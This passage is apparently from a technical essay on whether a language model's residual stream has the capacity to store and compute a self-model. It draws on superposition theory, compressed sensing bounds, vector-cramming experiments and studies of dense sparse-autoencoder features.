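The theorem's probability is over random choices of directions, whereas a trained network's directions are fixed. Averaging over inputs closes most of that gap by showing that, for most random choices of directions, a linear readout works for all but rare combinations of features. However, a trained network's directions are not random, and its features do not occur independently. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. This overlap usually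 helps, but it could cause a readout error when a text mentions Christmas in July. Vompa calls the connection between these results and the workings of language models speculative.

I would trust the typical-case formula more than the worst-case one as a guide to a self-model's everyday performance. But a useful self-model also has to work in unusual situations, where the combinations of features are least like those that shaped the directions in training.

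### Searching for the active features

The other active features completely determine the cross-talk that a linear readout treats as noise. A decoder that has all the feature directions can therefore estimate the cross-talk and remove it. Iterative hard thresholding, for example, starts with the linear readouts and keeps the k largest. It computes the stream vector that those k features would produce, subtracts it from h, uses the remainder to correct the estimates, and repeats these steps.

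Compressed sensing supplies the theory for such nonlinear readouts. Its best-known method, basis pursuit, considers every list of strengths f′ that would produce the observed vector h and chooses the one with the smallest total Σ|f′ⱼ|. With suitable directions, including random ones, a width of order

k ln(n/k)

is enough to recover every k-sparse input exactly.

Suppose that f is the true list and f + v is another list that produces the same h. The differences v satisfy Σvⱼwⱼ = 0, and basis pursuit finds f if every such v, apart from zero, increases the total it minimizes. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) describes this condition geometrically. The directions in which f can change without increasing the total form a cone, and the vectors v that leave h unchanged form a random subspace with n − d dimensions. Recovery succeeds if the cone and the subspace meet only at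 zero. A sparser f has a narrower cone, so h needs fewer dimensions d for this to happen.

*Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* identifies separate thresholds on k, the number of active features, for recovering all sparse inputs and for recovering most of them. Sparse inputs correspond to faces of a high-dimensional polytope, a solid with flat sides. A random projection into d dimensions can push a face into the interior, and the inputs on that face then can't be recovered. Below the first threshold no faces are lost, and up to the second, higher threshold nearly all of them survive.

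Vompa cites a proof that a transformer's layers can carry out this kind of iterative decoding, but it is uncertain whether they do. Vompa also tested whether iterative decoding explains the activations of Qwen3-4B better than a standard sparse autoencoder, which reads each feature in one step. Both kinds of decoder could use 32 features at a time. Replacing the activations with the standard autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. The loss rose by only 0.041 with a decoder that found features one after another, subtracting each before looking for the next. But iterative hard thresholding did worse than the standard autoencoder, raising the loss by 0.125 with 8 rounds and 0.132 with 16. The activations thus seem to contain information that some iterative methods recover and a one-step readout misses, but these results don't show whether the model's own later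 layers perform any such search.

### Ten million features in 8,192 dimensions

An example makes the formulas easier to compare. Let the width be d = 8,192 and the number of features n = 10 million (ln n ≈ 16.12), with random unit directions. Each active feature has strength 1, and a linear reading counts as correct if its error is below 1/2, so a threshold at 1/2 separates the active features from the inactive ones.

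For a linear readout that must work on every input, the overlap that all pairs stay below is

μ = √(4 ln(n)/d) = √(64.5/8,192) ≈ 0.089.

The condition kμ < 1/2 gives k < 5.6, so the guarantee covers five active features. Requiring the random choice of directions to succeed with 99% probability lowers the limit to 5.3, which still allows five. Applying the same kind of bound to sums of k overlaps, instead of to one pair at a time, extends the guarantee only to seven features. It cannot hold for ten, because the ten largest overlaps of a typical feature add up to about 0.56, and an input that combines them makes that feature's readout wrong.

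For typical inputs, the cross-talk in each readout has a standard deviation of √(k/d). The largest of n such errors is around √(2 ln n) ≈ 5.7 standard deviations. Keeping it below 1/2 requires

√(2 ln n)·√(k/d) < 1/2, or k < d/(8 ln n) = 8,192/128.9 ≈ 63.5.

So about 60 features can be active at once. This limit is approximate because the step omits the allowance for δ in Vompa's formula. At k = 60, the proved upper bound on the probability of any wrong reading is 0.77, which is weak, but the refined estimate is about 0.05. The proved bound falls to 0.01 when k is reduced to 47.

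Accuracy declines smoothly as the number of active features rises past 60. With 100 active features, about 60 of the ten million readings would be wrong by more than 1/2, and with 200 about 14,000 would be. The threshold is essential even at k = 60, where the raw linear estimates of all ten million features have a total squared error of about 10,000,000 × 60/8,192 ≈ 73,000, while the squares of the true strengths add up to 60. Nearly all of this error consists of small false readings of inactive features. Subtracting 1/2 and applying a ReLU removes almost all of them.

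For a nonlinear readout of one given k-sparse input, *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* provides a bound with explicit constants. Basis pursuit probably succeeds if

d ≥ 2k ln(n/k) + 5k/4 + 1.

At k = 379 the right-hand side is about 8,191.7, so the condition allows at most 379 active features. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) proves a simpler condition, d ≥ 2k ln n, which allows 254. If the same directions must work for every input, *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* gives the sufficient condition d ≥ 11.7k(1.5 + ln(n/k)), which allows 51.

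| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Condition on the width | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every input | d > 16k² ln n | 5 |
| Linear | Typical inputs | d > 8k ln n | about 60 |
| Nonlinear | Every input | d ≥ 11.7k(1.5 + ln(n/k)) | 51 |
| Nonlinear | Typical inputs | d ≥ 2k ln(n/k) + 5k/4 + 1 | 379 |

A linear readout that is allowed rare failures can therefore read about as many active features as a nonlinear search that is guaranteed to succeed. These comparisons are rough, because 51 is only the figure that Rudelson's constants guarantee, and the true limit may be higher. The nonlinear methods also recover each feature's exact strength, while the linear ones only detect whether it is present.

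Linear readings can be more accurate when fewer features are active. In the typical case, the limit on k is dε²/(2 ln n), so halving the permitted error ε reduces the limit by a factor of four. If all ten million readings must be accurate to within 1/4, about 15 features can be active, and if they must be accurate to within 0.1, only two can. A single readout is typically much more accurate than the worst of ten million. With 60 active features, its typical error is √(60/8,192) ≈ 0.086.

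### Counting bits

None of these codes can represent more combinations of features than the vector has states. Shi and colleagues give an upper bound of (1 + 2R/s)ᵈ distinguishable states for d coordinates, where each coordinate lies between −R and R and a decoder can tell two values apart only if they differ by at least s. At 16 bits per number, the vector in the example holds at most 131,072 bits.

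Superposition decides how to spend this capacity. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k active features from n, so naming them takes log₂ C(n, k) bits. For 60 features out of ten million,

log₂ C(10,000,000, 60) ≈ 1,123 bits,

which is less than 1% of the nominal capacity. Recording the strength of each feature at three bits would add only 180 more. Even the 379 features that a nonlinear readout can recover take only about 6,100 bits to name, or 4.7%.

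The same count explains why a large vocabulary takes few extra bits. Doubling n from 10 million to 20 million adds about one bit for each active feature, or 60 bits in all. Each additional active feature takes around 17 bits in this range and adds interference to every readout.

The vector could hold far more active features, 5,461, if it stored them as a plain list of feature numbers at 24 bits each. Vompa explains that a network would have difficulty with such a list because a small error in one entry can change it into the number of an unrelated feature, and training by gradual adjustment works badly with a code that jumps in this way. Superposition leaves much of this capacity unused, but a small error in the vector causes only a small error in each reading, and any later layer can read a feature in one step.

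### A whole text in one vector

Experiments with optimised vectors show how much of the nominal capacity a real model can use. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one vector in front of a text and kept the model's weights fixed. They adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps, until the model predicted the text from it. Each text needed its own optimisation, which took up to 20 minutes on a powerful processor for the larger models. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose width is 4,096, a single vector was enough for the model to predict a passage of 1,568 tokens.

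A token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most about 17 bits, so at most 3,862 arbitrary tokens would fit into the vector's 65,536 bits. But the model can guess many tokens of an ordinary text without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. They found a reduction of about 4,866 bits for books, or 7.4% of the nominal capacity. The reduction was similar for fan fiction published after the model's release (4,769) and for random words (4,541), even though the model could reconstruct only 792 tokens of random words. The limit seems to be on information rather than on the number of tokens.

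The vector takes up more space than the passage would as a plain text file. A conventional coding scheme guided by a much smaller language model, Pythia-160M, shrinks the same kind of text by a factor of almost seven.

Capacity also differed among four models with a width of 2,048. A single vector held 128 tokens in OPT-1.3B, 160 in Pythia-1.4B, 384 in OLMo-1B and 512 in Llama-3.2-1B. Width alone therefore does not determine usable capacity. The layers that read the vector also matter, as the comparison of linear and nonlinear readouts would suggest.

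Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a weakness in the original test. Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reconstructed if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens when given the correct earlier tokens at each step. The remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens. When the model had to generate the text on its own, it did not recover from an error there. Tarasov and colleagues instead lengthened the target one token at a time and continued only while reconstruction was perfect. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average from one vector.

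Tarasov and colleagues also tested how much of the network this takes by cutting models down to their first few layers, briefly retraining them and repeating the experiment. With one, two, four and eight layers, Qwen3-8B reconstructed 119, 180, 304 and 625 tokens, compared with 774 for the whole model. They suggest that width stores the compressed text and depth unpacks it. That fits the theory, in which recovering many features from one vector takes repeated computation.

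The crammed vectors did not work as general-purpose summaries. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, Llama's accuracy fell from 62% to 41% when a vector encoding the passage was placed before the passage itself. On another benchmark, which required written answers, it produced no valid ones. A random vector in the same place did little harm. When Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the crammed vector in the first several layers, accuracy recovered, but the model could no longer reconstruct the text. The vector seems to steer the model towards one output instead of giving it information to reason with.

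These experiments don't show that a model could keep a 1,500-token self-description in its residual stream. An outside optimiser found each vector, whereas a model would have to compute its self-description in a few layers. The model also produced the text one token at a time, over more than a thousand passes, and each pass could use the tokens already written. A layer that needs several facts about the model's current state, however, has to read them together in a single pass.

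### Sharing the stream with the task

In superposition, features about the model and features about the text count towards the same k. Suppose a task keeps 50 features active in the example with 8,192 dimensions, and a self-model adds ten. The typical cross-talk rises only from 0.078 to 0.086, but the probability that at least one of the ten million readings is wrong rises from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 20. Such a small self-model therefore makes readings modestly less reliable, for the task's features as well as its own.

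That calculation is stricter than necessary, because no layer reads ten million features at once. At this width, a typical MLP layer has 32,768 neurons, each with one readout. Substituting that number for n in d/(8 ln n) raises the limit from 63 active features to about 98. A self-monitoring circuit with only a few readouts could tolerate even more active features. At k = 60, a single reading of the model's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, would typically be off by about 9 percentage points, which is accurate enough to decide whether to add a warning unless the confidence is close to the threshold for adding one.

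A much richer running account would become hard to read long before it reached the limit on how many bits the vector can hold. With a thousand self-features active at full strength in random directions, the typical cross-talk would be √(1,000/8,192) ≈ 0.35, even if the task added nothing. About 15% of linear readings would then be off by more than 1/2, and basis pursuit would not be guaranteed to succeed either, since 1,000 exceeds its limit of 379. Giving each of these features its own dimension would avoid the interference but take up 12% of the width.

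## Whether computing a self-model needs more width than storing one

A model might output "I am uncertain because these two memories conflict". The two memories may already be features in the residual stream, but the conflict between them is a new feature. Some layer has to compute it from the two memories, and a later layer has to connect it to the uncertainty. A self-model that includes such relations therefore depends on how many new features a network can compute, and this number grows much more slowly with width than the number of features it can store.

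### A limit from counting

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, compared the two. If only a few features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to log n′ is enough to store n′ features that are each either present or absent. For computing, they studied tasks with n such features as input and n′ outputs, where each output is the AND of two inputs: 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a network of width d can perform every task of this kind if someone sets its weights suitably. The number of outputs can then be at most of order

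d²/log d.

At a width of 4,096 this is about 2 million, ignoring constants.

The proof counts tasks. Take any n′ different pairs of inputs. A task also specifies which output reports which pair, so there are n′! tasks, one for each ordering. They are all different functions, so each needs its own setting of the weights. To distinguish n′! settings, the weights must hold at least

log₂(n′!) ≈ n′ log₂ n′ bits.

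If the network has a fixed number of layers, each with a d × d weight matrix, and a fixed number of bits per weight, its weights hold a constant times d² bits. So d² must be at least of order n′ log n′, which is the same limit rearranged.

The proof doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the activations represent features, so the limit applies to any form of superposition. The proof also extends to networks that make some errors. Adler and Shavit let the network fail on a fixed share of the test inputs, below one half, and consider only orderings that differ from each other on more than twice that share. The network's outputs then still match its own task on more test inputs than they match any other, and enough orderings remain to prove a limit of the same form.

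The limit applies to an architecture that can perform the whole family of tasks. A network built for only one of those tasks may be much smaller. More layers or more precise weights raise the limit, and it becomes weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

### Every relation among 10,000 features

A self-model with 10,000 features has 10,000 × 9,999, or about 100 million, ordered pairs. The order matters for relations such as "this memory overrides that one". If every pairwise relation had to be computable at one layer, the bound would ask for a width of

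√(n′ ln n′) = √(10⁸ × 18.4) ≈ 43,000,

ignoring constants. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384.

The constants make a large difference, though. By exact count, the orderings take about 2.5 billion bits. The MLP layer of a typical transformer has about 8d² weights, which hold 128d² bits at 16 bits each, so a width of about 4,400 would provide enough bits. Trained weights probably don't use all 16 bits. With two usable bits per weight, the required width would be about 12,500.

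A more serious objection is that these 2.5 billion bits specify only the order of the outputs, and a self-model needs just one order. If the order is left open, there is only one way to select all the pairs, so the count gives no lower limit. An arbitrary half of the pairs would take about 100 million bits to specify, which would fit in an MLP layer of width 900 at 16 bits per weight. The figure of 43,000 is therefore what a network needs to be able to learn any arrangement of relations, which is much more than any particular self-model requires.

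### Sharing neurons between computations

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can perform one fixed task, computing the AND of every pair of features, with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so after the ReLU it outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if there are none. To compute whether features a and b are both active, a readout averages all the neurons that read both. Each of these neurons outputs 1 if a and b are the only active features, and 0 if only a is active.

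Other active features cause errors. Suppose a and c are active but b is not, and c is in the subsets of 3% of the neurons being averaged. Those neurons output 1, so the readout gives 0.03 instead of 0. With sparse inputs and enough neurons, this error stays below any chosen tolerance. If the n inputs are themselves in superposition, the required width is of order √n, ignoring the dependence on the tolerance and powers of log n.

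For 10,000 features, √n is only 100, but the logarithms can outweigh everything else at realistic sizes. In the simpler version, where each input has its own dimension, the number of neurons grows as log⁸ n, which Shi and colleagues point out is large in practice. With base-2 logarithms, log⁸ n is almost a billion for 10,000 features, whereas one neuron for each unordered pair would take 50 million. The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but it doesn't give a useful estimate for a real model.

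Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give formulas with explicit constants for a related problem. They ask how wide a vector with random feature directions must be for separate threshold units to read every pairwise AND correctly. Each unit adds the readings of two features and compares the sum with a threshold between 1 and 2. For typical inputs with k of n features active, the required width is, to leading order,

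k(3λ₁ + λ₀)², where λ₁ = √(2 ln k) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(n − k)).

Reading the features takes k(λ₁ + λ₀)² dimensions. For 10,000 features with 50 active, the formulas give about 8,000 dimensions for the ANDs and 2,500 for the features. The ANDs need more because the sum of the two lowest active readings must exceed the sum of the highest active and highest inactive readings. If the network must be correct on every input, not only on typical ones, a threshold fixed at 3/2 requires on the order of k² ln n dimensions.

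This formula counts only the width of the vector. Each AND still needs a separate unit, and at width 8,192 an MLP layer typically has 32,768 neurons, far fewer than the 50 million pairs. A wide enough stream therefore lets the next layer read only the pairs its neurons are set up for. Writing all the results back would take much more width. With 50 active features, 1,225 pairs are active, and if their results were written in random directions, the typical cross-talk at width 8,192 would be √(1,225/8,192) ≈ 0.39.

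### How errors build up over layers

An explanation such as "I am uncertain because these memories conflict" takes several steps, and errors in each step carry over into the next. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, the error could grow exponentially with the number of layers, so they put a correction layer between successive computing layers to reconstruct a cleaner version of the same features. With these correction layers, a network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, on all but a negligible share of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the supporting argument is still a proof sketch with draft material.

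Adler and Shavit get closer to their own limit, with a width of order √n′ log n′. In the simplest part of their construction, each output has its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs go to that set. Thresholds then remove the noise completely, so error doesn't accumulate from one stage to the next. But the proof assumes at most two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log n, and k·2ᵏ is above 10,000 at k = 10.

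Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logic gates to whole small networks. Their calculation of how errors spread through several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrected it with a modified construction. It packs T small circuits, each r neurons wide, into a network of width d, with at most z circuits active at once. The number that fit is about

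T ≈ d²/(z²r²),

ignoring logarithms. Like Adler and Shavit's limit, it grows with the square of the width.

Most of the error comes from inactive circuits. Activity leaks from the active circuits into inactive ones that share some of their neurons, and the weights of the inactive circuits turn the leaked activity into noise that re-enters the active circuits one layer later. Without any suppression, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Tr/d) per layer. The corrected construction keeps a neuron at zero unless an active circuit uses it, which blocks most of the noise. From layer 2 on, the error in an active circuit at layer ℓ is then about

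√((ℓ − 1)·z·T·r²/d²).

If a network of width 8,192 runs 4,000 circuits of eight neurons each, with five circuits active, the circuits together have almost four times as many neurons as each layer of the network. Relative to a signal of size 1 and ignoring constants, the error is then about 0.14 at layer 2, 0.41 at layer 10 and 0.97 at layer 50. Without suppression, it would roughly double at every layer. A long chain of self-monitoring steps would therefore need fewer circuits or further correction along the way.

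*Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected framework on networks with hand-written weights. The framework worked when T(r/d)² was below 0.004, which left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. If the same threshold holds at width 8,192, about 4,200 eight-neuron circuits would fit, so the example above is close to the limit.

### Whether trained networks compute this way

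A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The best-known test was a toy model of "compressed computation" that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its 50 ReLU neurons seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Computing 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the other 50 would give an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature, but the trained network's error was only about 0.06.

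Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the model's design. The model placed its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions, and a connection carried them past the neurons to the output. The neurons therefore had to produce, in effect, ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. The network's advantage came from fitting this mixture. It disappeared when they set M to zero, and a network trained with the mixture lost its advantage as soon as they moved it to the task without the mixture.

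A commenter on their post suggested that squared error was the wrong training signal because it tolerates a few large errors, and proposed a loss that penalises them more. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tried this on the clean task. With squared error, the network again learned only half of the functions. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the loss was about 28 times lower than for a network that learns only half of them.

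They also worked out how the network does it. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron responds to ten to twelve inputs. When they moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, the largest output became the one for the second input in every pair they tested. Given the sets of neurons, they needed only three numbers to build a network with 13% more loss than the trained one.

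The three papers, which share Heimersheim as an author, are good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least under some losses. Shi and colleagues also cite small networks that learned the routing scheme from Adler and Shavit's construction when trained on sparse ANDs. But the fourth-power network has only one computing layer, so it avoids the noise that appears from layer 2 on. Language models train with a different loss on a very different task. They plausibly compute many features with shared neurons, but these experiments don't show how close they come to the theoretical limits.

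Finding a computed feature in a language model would not settle whether computing a self-model needs more width than storing one, either. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable, even though the network doesn't use them. A probe that detects "these two memories conflict" could succeed for the same reason.

The d²/log d limit is proved for worst-case families, and the constructions are proved for designed weights or random directions. Applying either to a trained model's self-knowledge is an inference. Adler and Shavit suggest one way to narrow the gap between these theorems and trained models, though they don't attempt a proof. If training on different orderings of the same text produced sufficiently different functions, a language model's weights would have to satisfy a similar lower limit.

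### A few relations at a time

A self-model doesn't need all 100 million relations at once. Ten active features form only 45 unordered pairs, and explaining a doubtful answer may require just one of them. A network can also spread the work across layers, with one layer retrieving the memories, a later one comparing them, and a third using the result to lower the model's confidence.

Depth also multiplies the number of weights. The 2.5 billion bits from the earlier example are about 2% of the bits in a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. If different layers can compute different relations, the requirement of 43,000 dimensions at a single layer no longer applies.

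Choosing which computation to run can also take few neurons. A comment on *Rotations in Superposition* cites Ferrando and colleagues, who found features that track whether a model recognises a person or thing and control whether the model looks up facts about them. According to the comment, the recognition circuit in GPT-2 Small is a single neuron in the first layer, while the lookup it controls is far more complex. Whether a name is familiar is a small piece of self-knowledge, and the network computes it without comparing all its memories.

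This reply is convincing for relations that training has prepared the model to compute. An unfamiliar relation is harder, because the model can compute it in one pass only if its weights already contain a suitable circuit. The model could store a separate circuit for each pair, which again approaches the quadratic limit, or use one general comparison circuit for many pairs. A general circuit needs a way to mark which two contents to compare.

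### Marking a state as the model's own

The same need arises when a self-model has to bind content to a marker for "this is my state". In the earlier example, with Rome in the prompt and Paris as the likely answer, adding the marker to the stream didn't show which city it belonged to. Computing an AND afterwards doesn't help, because "Rome and mine" and "Paris and mine" would both equal 1. The network has to bind the content while the two are still distinguishable, for example at an earlier layer or another token position.

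None of the theorems above deals with this problem directly, but they allow a rough estimate of its cost. An attention head could copy Paris from where it is represented as the likely answer and change its direction on the way:

h = w_Rome + B·w_Paris + …

Here B is a fixed matrix that turns the direction for any content into a direction for "this content, as my state". A single matrix works for every content and has d² weights, or about 17 million at width 4,096. If a network instead used a separate AND for each of 10,000 contents, Adler and Shavit's formula would give a width of about 300, or about 650 with four different markers, again ignoring constants. Binding needs much less width than relating every content to every other, because the number of combinations grows only in proportion to the number of contents.

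The required width increases more when the model keeps several bound states active while working on something else. Li and colleagues show that this width grows in proportion to the total activity in the vector, including unrelated activity that nothing reads. If ten of 10,000 possible bound states are active and later layers must be able to read the AND of any two, their formula gives about 1,150 dimensions for these states alone. This rises to about 6,900 if the task keeps 50 other features active. Thirty bound states alongside the same task would need about 11,700 dimensions, too many for a stream of width 8,192.

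These figures are only a guide because the formula assumes random directions and is exact only in the limit of many active features. Training could do better by giving frequently used states well-separated directions. It could do worse if the direction for "Paris, as my answer" stays close to the one for Paris itself, because the model would then easily confuse its own state with the text.

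## Whether information about the model's own state is sparse or dense

A model may need to register a conflict between two memories only once in a long text, so superposition can store a feature for the conflict with little interference. The model's confidence in the next word matters at every token, so a feature for it would constantly interfere with others. The bandwidth argument assumes that most information about a model's own state is like confidence and matters at every token.

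Standing facts about the model are unlikely to be dense, because they enter the residual stream only where they are relevant to the text. It is harder to judge whether the running account of the model's current states is dense.

### How often a feature can be active and still share

In the earlier example with two features in one number, recovery was almost perfect when each feature was active 1% of the time and useless at 50%. Something similar happens in a wide vector. Suppose that all n features have random directions and the same probability p of being active, so about pn are active at once. For linear readouts on typical inputs, the earlier limit on k becomes

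pn < d/(8 ln n).

At a width of 8,192, this gives:

| Share of tokens on which each feature is active | Features that can share the stream |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 756,000 |
| 0.1% | about 90,000 |
| 1% | about 11,000 |
| 10% | about 1,400 |
| 50% | about 350 |

A layer with 8,192 dimensions can give 8,192 features a perpendicular direction each, whatever the value of p. With a linear readout, letting features share dimensions therefore fits more of them only if p is below 1/(8 ln d), or about 1.4% at this width. By the formula for basis pursuit, the break-even point is about 25%, but it is uncertain whether a model's own layers carry out a search like basis pursuit.

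A feature that is always active at the same strength carries no information, and it does no harm because every readout can subtract its contribution as a constant. Features that are always active but vary in strength are harder to handle.

### Features that occur together

The table is based on the assumption that features vary independently, which is doubtful for a self-model because low confidence, a flat next-token distribution and a tendency to hedge probably occur together.

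Take the extreme case of three features that always have the same value s. Give all three the same direction, with length 1/√3 instead of 1. Each readout then returns

(f₁ + f₂ + f₃)/3 = s.

One dimension holds all three features exactly, even if they are active at every token. Two thirds of each feature's reading is interference from the other two, and the reading is correct only with that interference included.

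Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) generalised this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. If n features vary in only d independent ways, the best linear code of width d makes the interference on feature i equal to (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is proportional to the feature's own value. Real data fit this pattern only approximately, and a ReLU can then remove some of the leftover error. The squared lengths ‖wᵢ‖² sum to d in the linear code, compared with about n in a code that filters out interference, so training that penalises large weights favours the linear code.

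Prieto and colleagues tested this on text. Each training example recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage from WikiText-103, and a network like the toy models of 2022 compressed and reconstructed that record. The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. No two of these directions were perpendicular, yet a linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

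The word "Beatles" was a more extreme case. The network hardly recovered it when it was the only word in the input, but in real passages R² was above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. Much of the reconstruction seems to have come from related words.

A self-model could save much width this way, but it would make errors like the one in Vompa's example of Christmas in July. If only one of the three features above is active, all three read 1/3. Similarly, a confidence reading that relied on features that usually accompany confidence would be wrong when either was present without the other. The network Prieto and colleagues studied is also far simpler than a transformer, and they don't fully explain when helpful interference prevails over filtering.

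### Dense directions in Gemma 2 2B

Sparse autoencoders can be used to look for dense features in a real model. Many of their dictionary entries are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and some researchers had treated these entries as artefacts and tried to train them away. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines them in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and counts an entry as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

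Sun and colleagues first tested whether the dense entries came from the model or from the autoencoder's training. They trained an autoencoder on activations from layer 25, the model's last, then zeroed the part of the activations in the space spanned by its dense entries and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. If the training procedure created dense entries by itself, it should have created them again, but almost none appeared. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of sparse entries, the new autoencoder still had many dense ones. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 entries, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense entries.

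This is good evidence that some directions in the stream are in use most of the time, but it doesn't show that each dense entry matches one dense feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense entries are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that others span the right space with the wrong axes.

Most of the densest entries came in pairs that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. In the 2022 toy models, an opposite pair meant that two unrelated features shared a dimension. Here it more likely means that a single quantity can be positive or negative. Activations in a sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so it needs one entry for the quantity's positive values and another for its negative values.

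Sun and colleagues sorted the dense entries into six classes with automatic tests:

| Class | What the direction tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Parts of the stream with little direct effect on the output | More than 0.2 of the entry's reading weights lie in the ten directions that affect the output least |
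| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens start with the same character |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts activity with a score (AUC) above 0.75 |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Position and word class dominate the early layers, context-binding directions appear in the middle layers, and directions that shape the output appear in the final layers. These classes cover fewer than half of the dense entries, so the function of most of the entries is unknown.

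Few dictionary entries are dense. At layer 25, the 21 dense alphabet entries made up about a fifth of all dense entries, which implies roughly a hundred in a dictionary of 16,384. Even if each had its own dimension, they would take up less than 5% of the model's width of 2,304, and each pair of opposite entries needs only one dimension.

### Entropy, position and topic

The nullspace class contains the best candidate for self-monitoring. Some of its directions regulate the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely the next-token prediction is spread across tokens, even though the output matrix maps these directions to nearly zero.

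The mechanism depends on a normalisation step called RMSNorm, which divides the final stream vector by its overall size before the output matrix is applied. Suppose the part of the vector that the output matrix uses has length 1, and the model adds a perpendicular component of length 1 that the matrix doesn't use. The whole vector now has length √2, so normalisation shrinks the useful part by that factor. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores previously differed by 2, they now differ by 1.41, and the probability of the more likely token falls from 88% to 80%.

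Sun and colleagues found a pair of opposite entries whose activity closely followed the output's entropy. Removing their direction lowered the entropy and had a much larger effect than removing random directions. The effect shrank considerably when they held the normalisation factor fixed, as the mechanism predicts. Other nullspace directions had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is uncertain.

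The stream therefore contains a dense quantity that is closely tied to how undecided the model's output is, and the network uses it. This meets a lenient definition of a self-model, but a thermostat's setting is also closely tied to the room's temperature, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of one. In the last layer, almost nothing except the normalisation and the output matrix can still read the entropy direction. An earlier direction of this kind that also changed what the model reported about its confidence would be better evidence, but Sun and colleagues did not look for one.

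Position trackers are weaker evidence. They are dense because predicting a full stop depends on how far into the sentence the model is. Some of them follow real paragraphs and ignore line breaks that the researchers inserted, so they represent the structure of the text and not just its punctuation. Nothing suggests that the model uses the distance from the start of the text as information about how far its own processing has got, although the distance could be described that way.

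Context-binding directions are more relevant to how much capacity a self-model needs than as examples of a self-model. One pair at layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether the directions affected the model's output, Sun and colleagues pushed its activations towards one end of a pair while it continued a text. For several pairs, when the push changed the topic, the new topic was mostly what that end had stood for earlier in the same text. For the layer-12 pair, a language model acting as judge failed to place 4% of the completions when given examples from the same text to compare them with, and 71% when the examples came from other texts.

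Sun and colleagues suggest that these dense directions act as registers, which hold whatever idea is currently active. Alternatively, they may represent something general and abstract that nobody has managed to describe. If they are registers, a model could reuse a single direction for many contents over the course of a text. A self-model could likewise use a few registers for the model's upcoming output instead of a permanent feature for every possible content. However, the experiments only showed registers for topics, and a later layer would still need a way to determine what a register currently represents.

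### What sparse autoencoders leave out

All of this evidence comes from autoencoders designed on the assumption that features are sparse. They can activate only a few entries per token, and a dense feature uses one of them on a large share of tokens. Leaving the feature out can therefore give a lower training loss, even though it adds some reconstruction error. The dense entries that Sun and colleagues found may represent only the features too prominent to leave out.

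The omitted part is large. Shi and colleagues report a formula fitted to autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which a dictionary of N entries leaves the following share of the variance unexplained:

0.186 + 2.708·N^(−0.317).

That is 31% for 16,384 entries and 22% for a million. According to the formula, no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6%, although that figure is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested.

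The omitted part also has structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation, and more than 90% of the variation in the error's size. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones. Engels and Smith explain this partly by features that the dictionary has not yet learned and partly by a dense component that isn't confined to a few dimensions. Sparse-recovery theorems do not directly cover activations with such a component.

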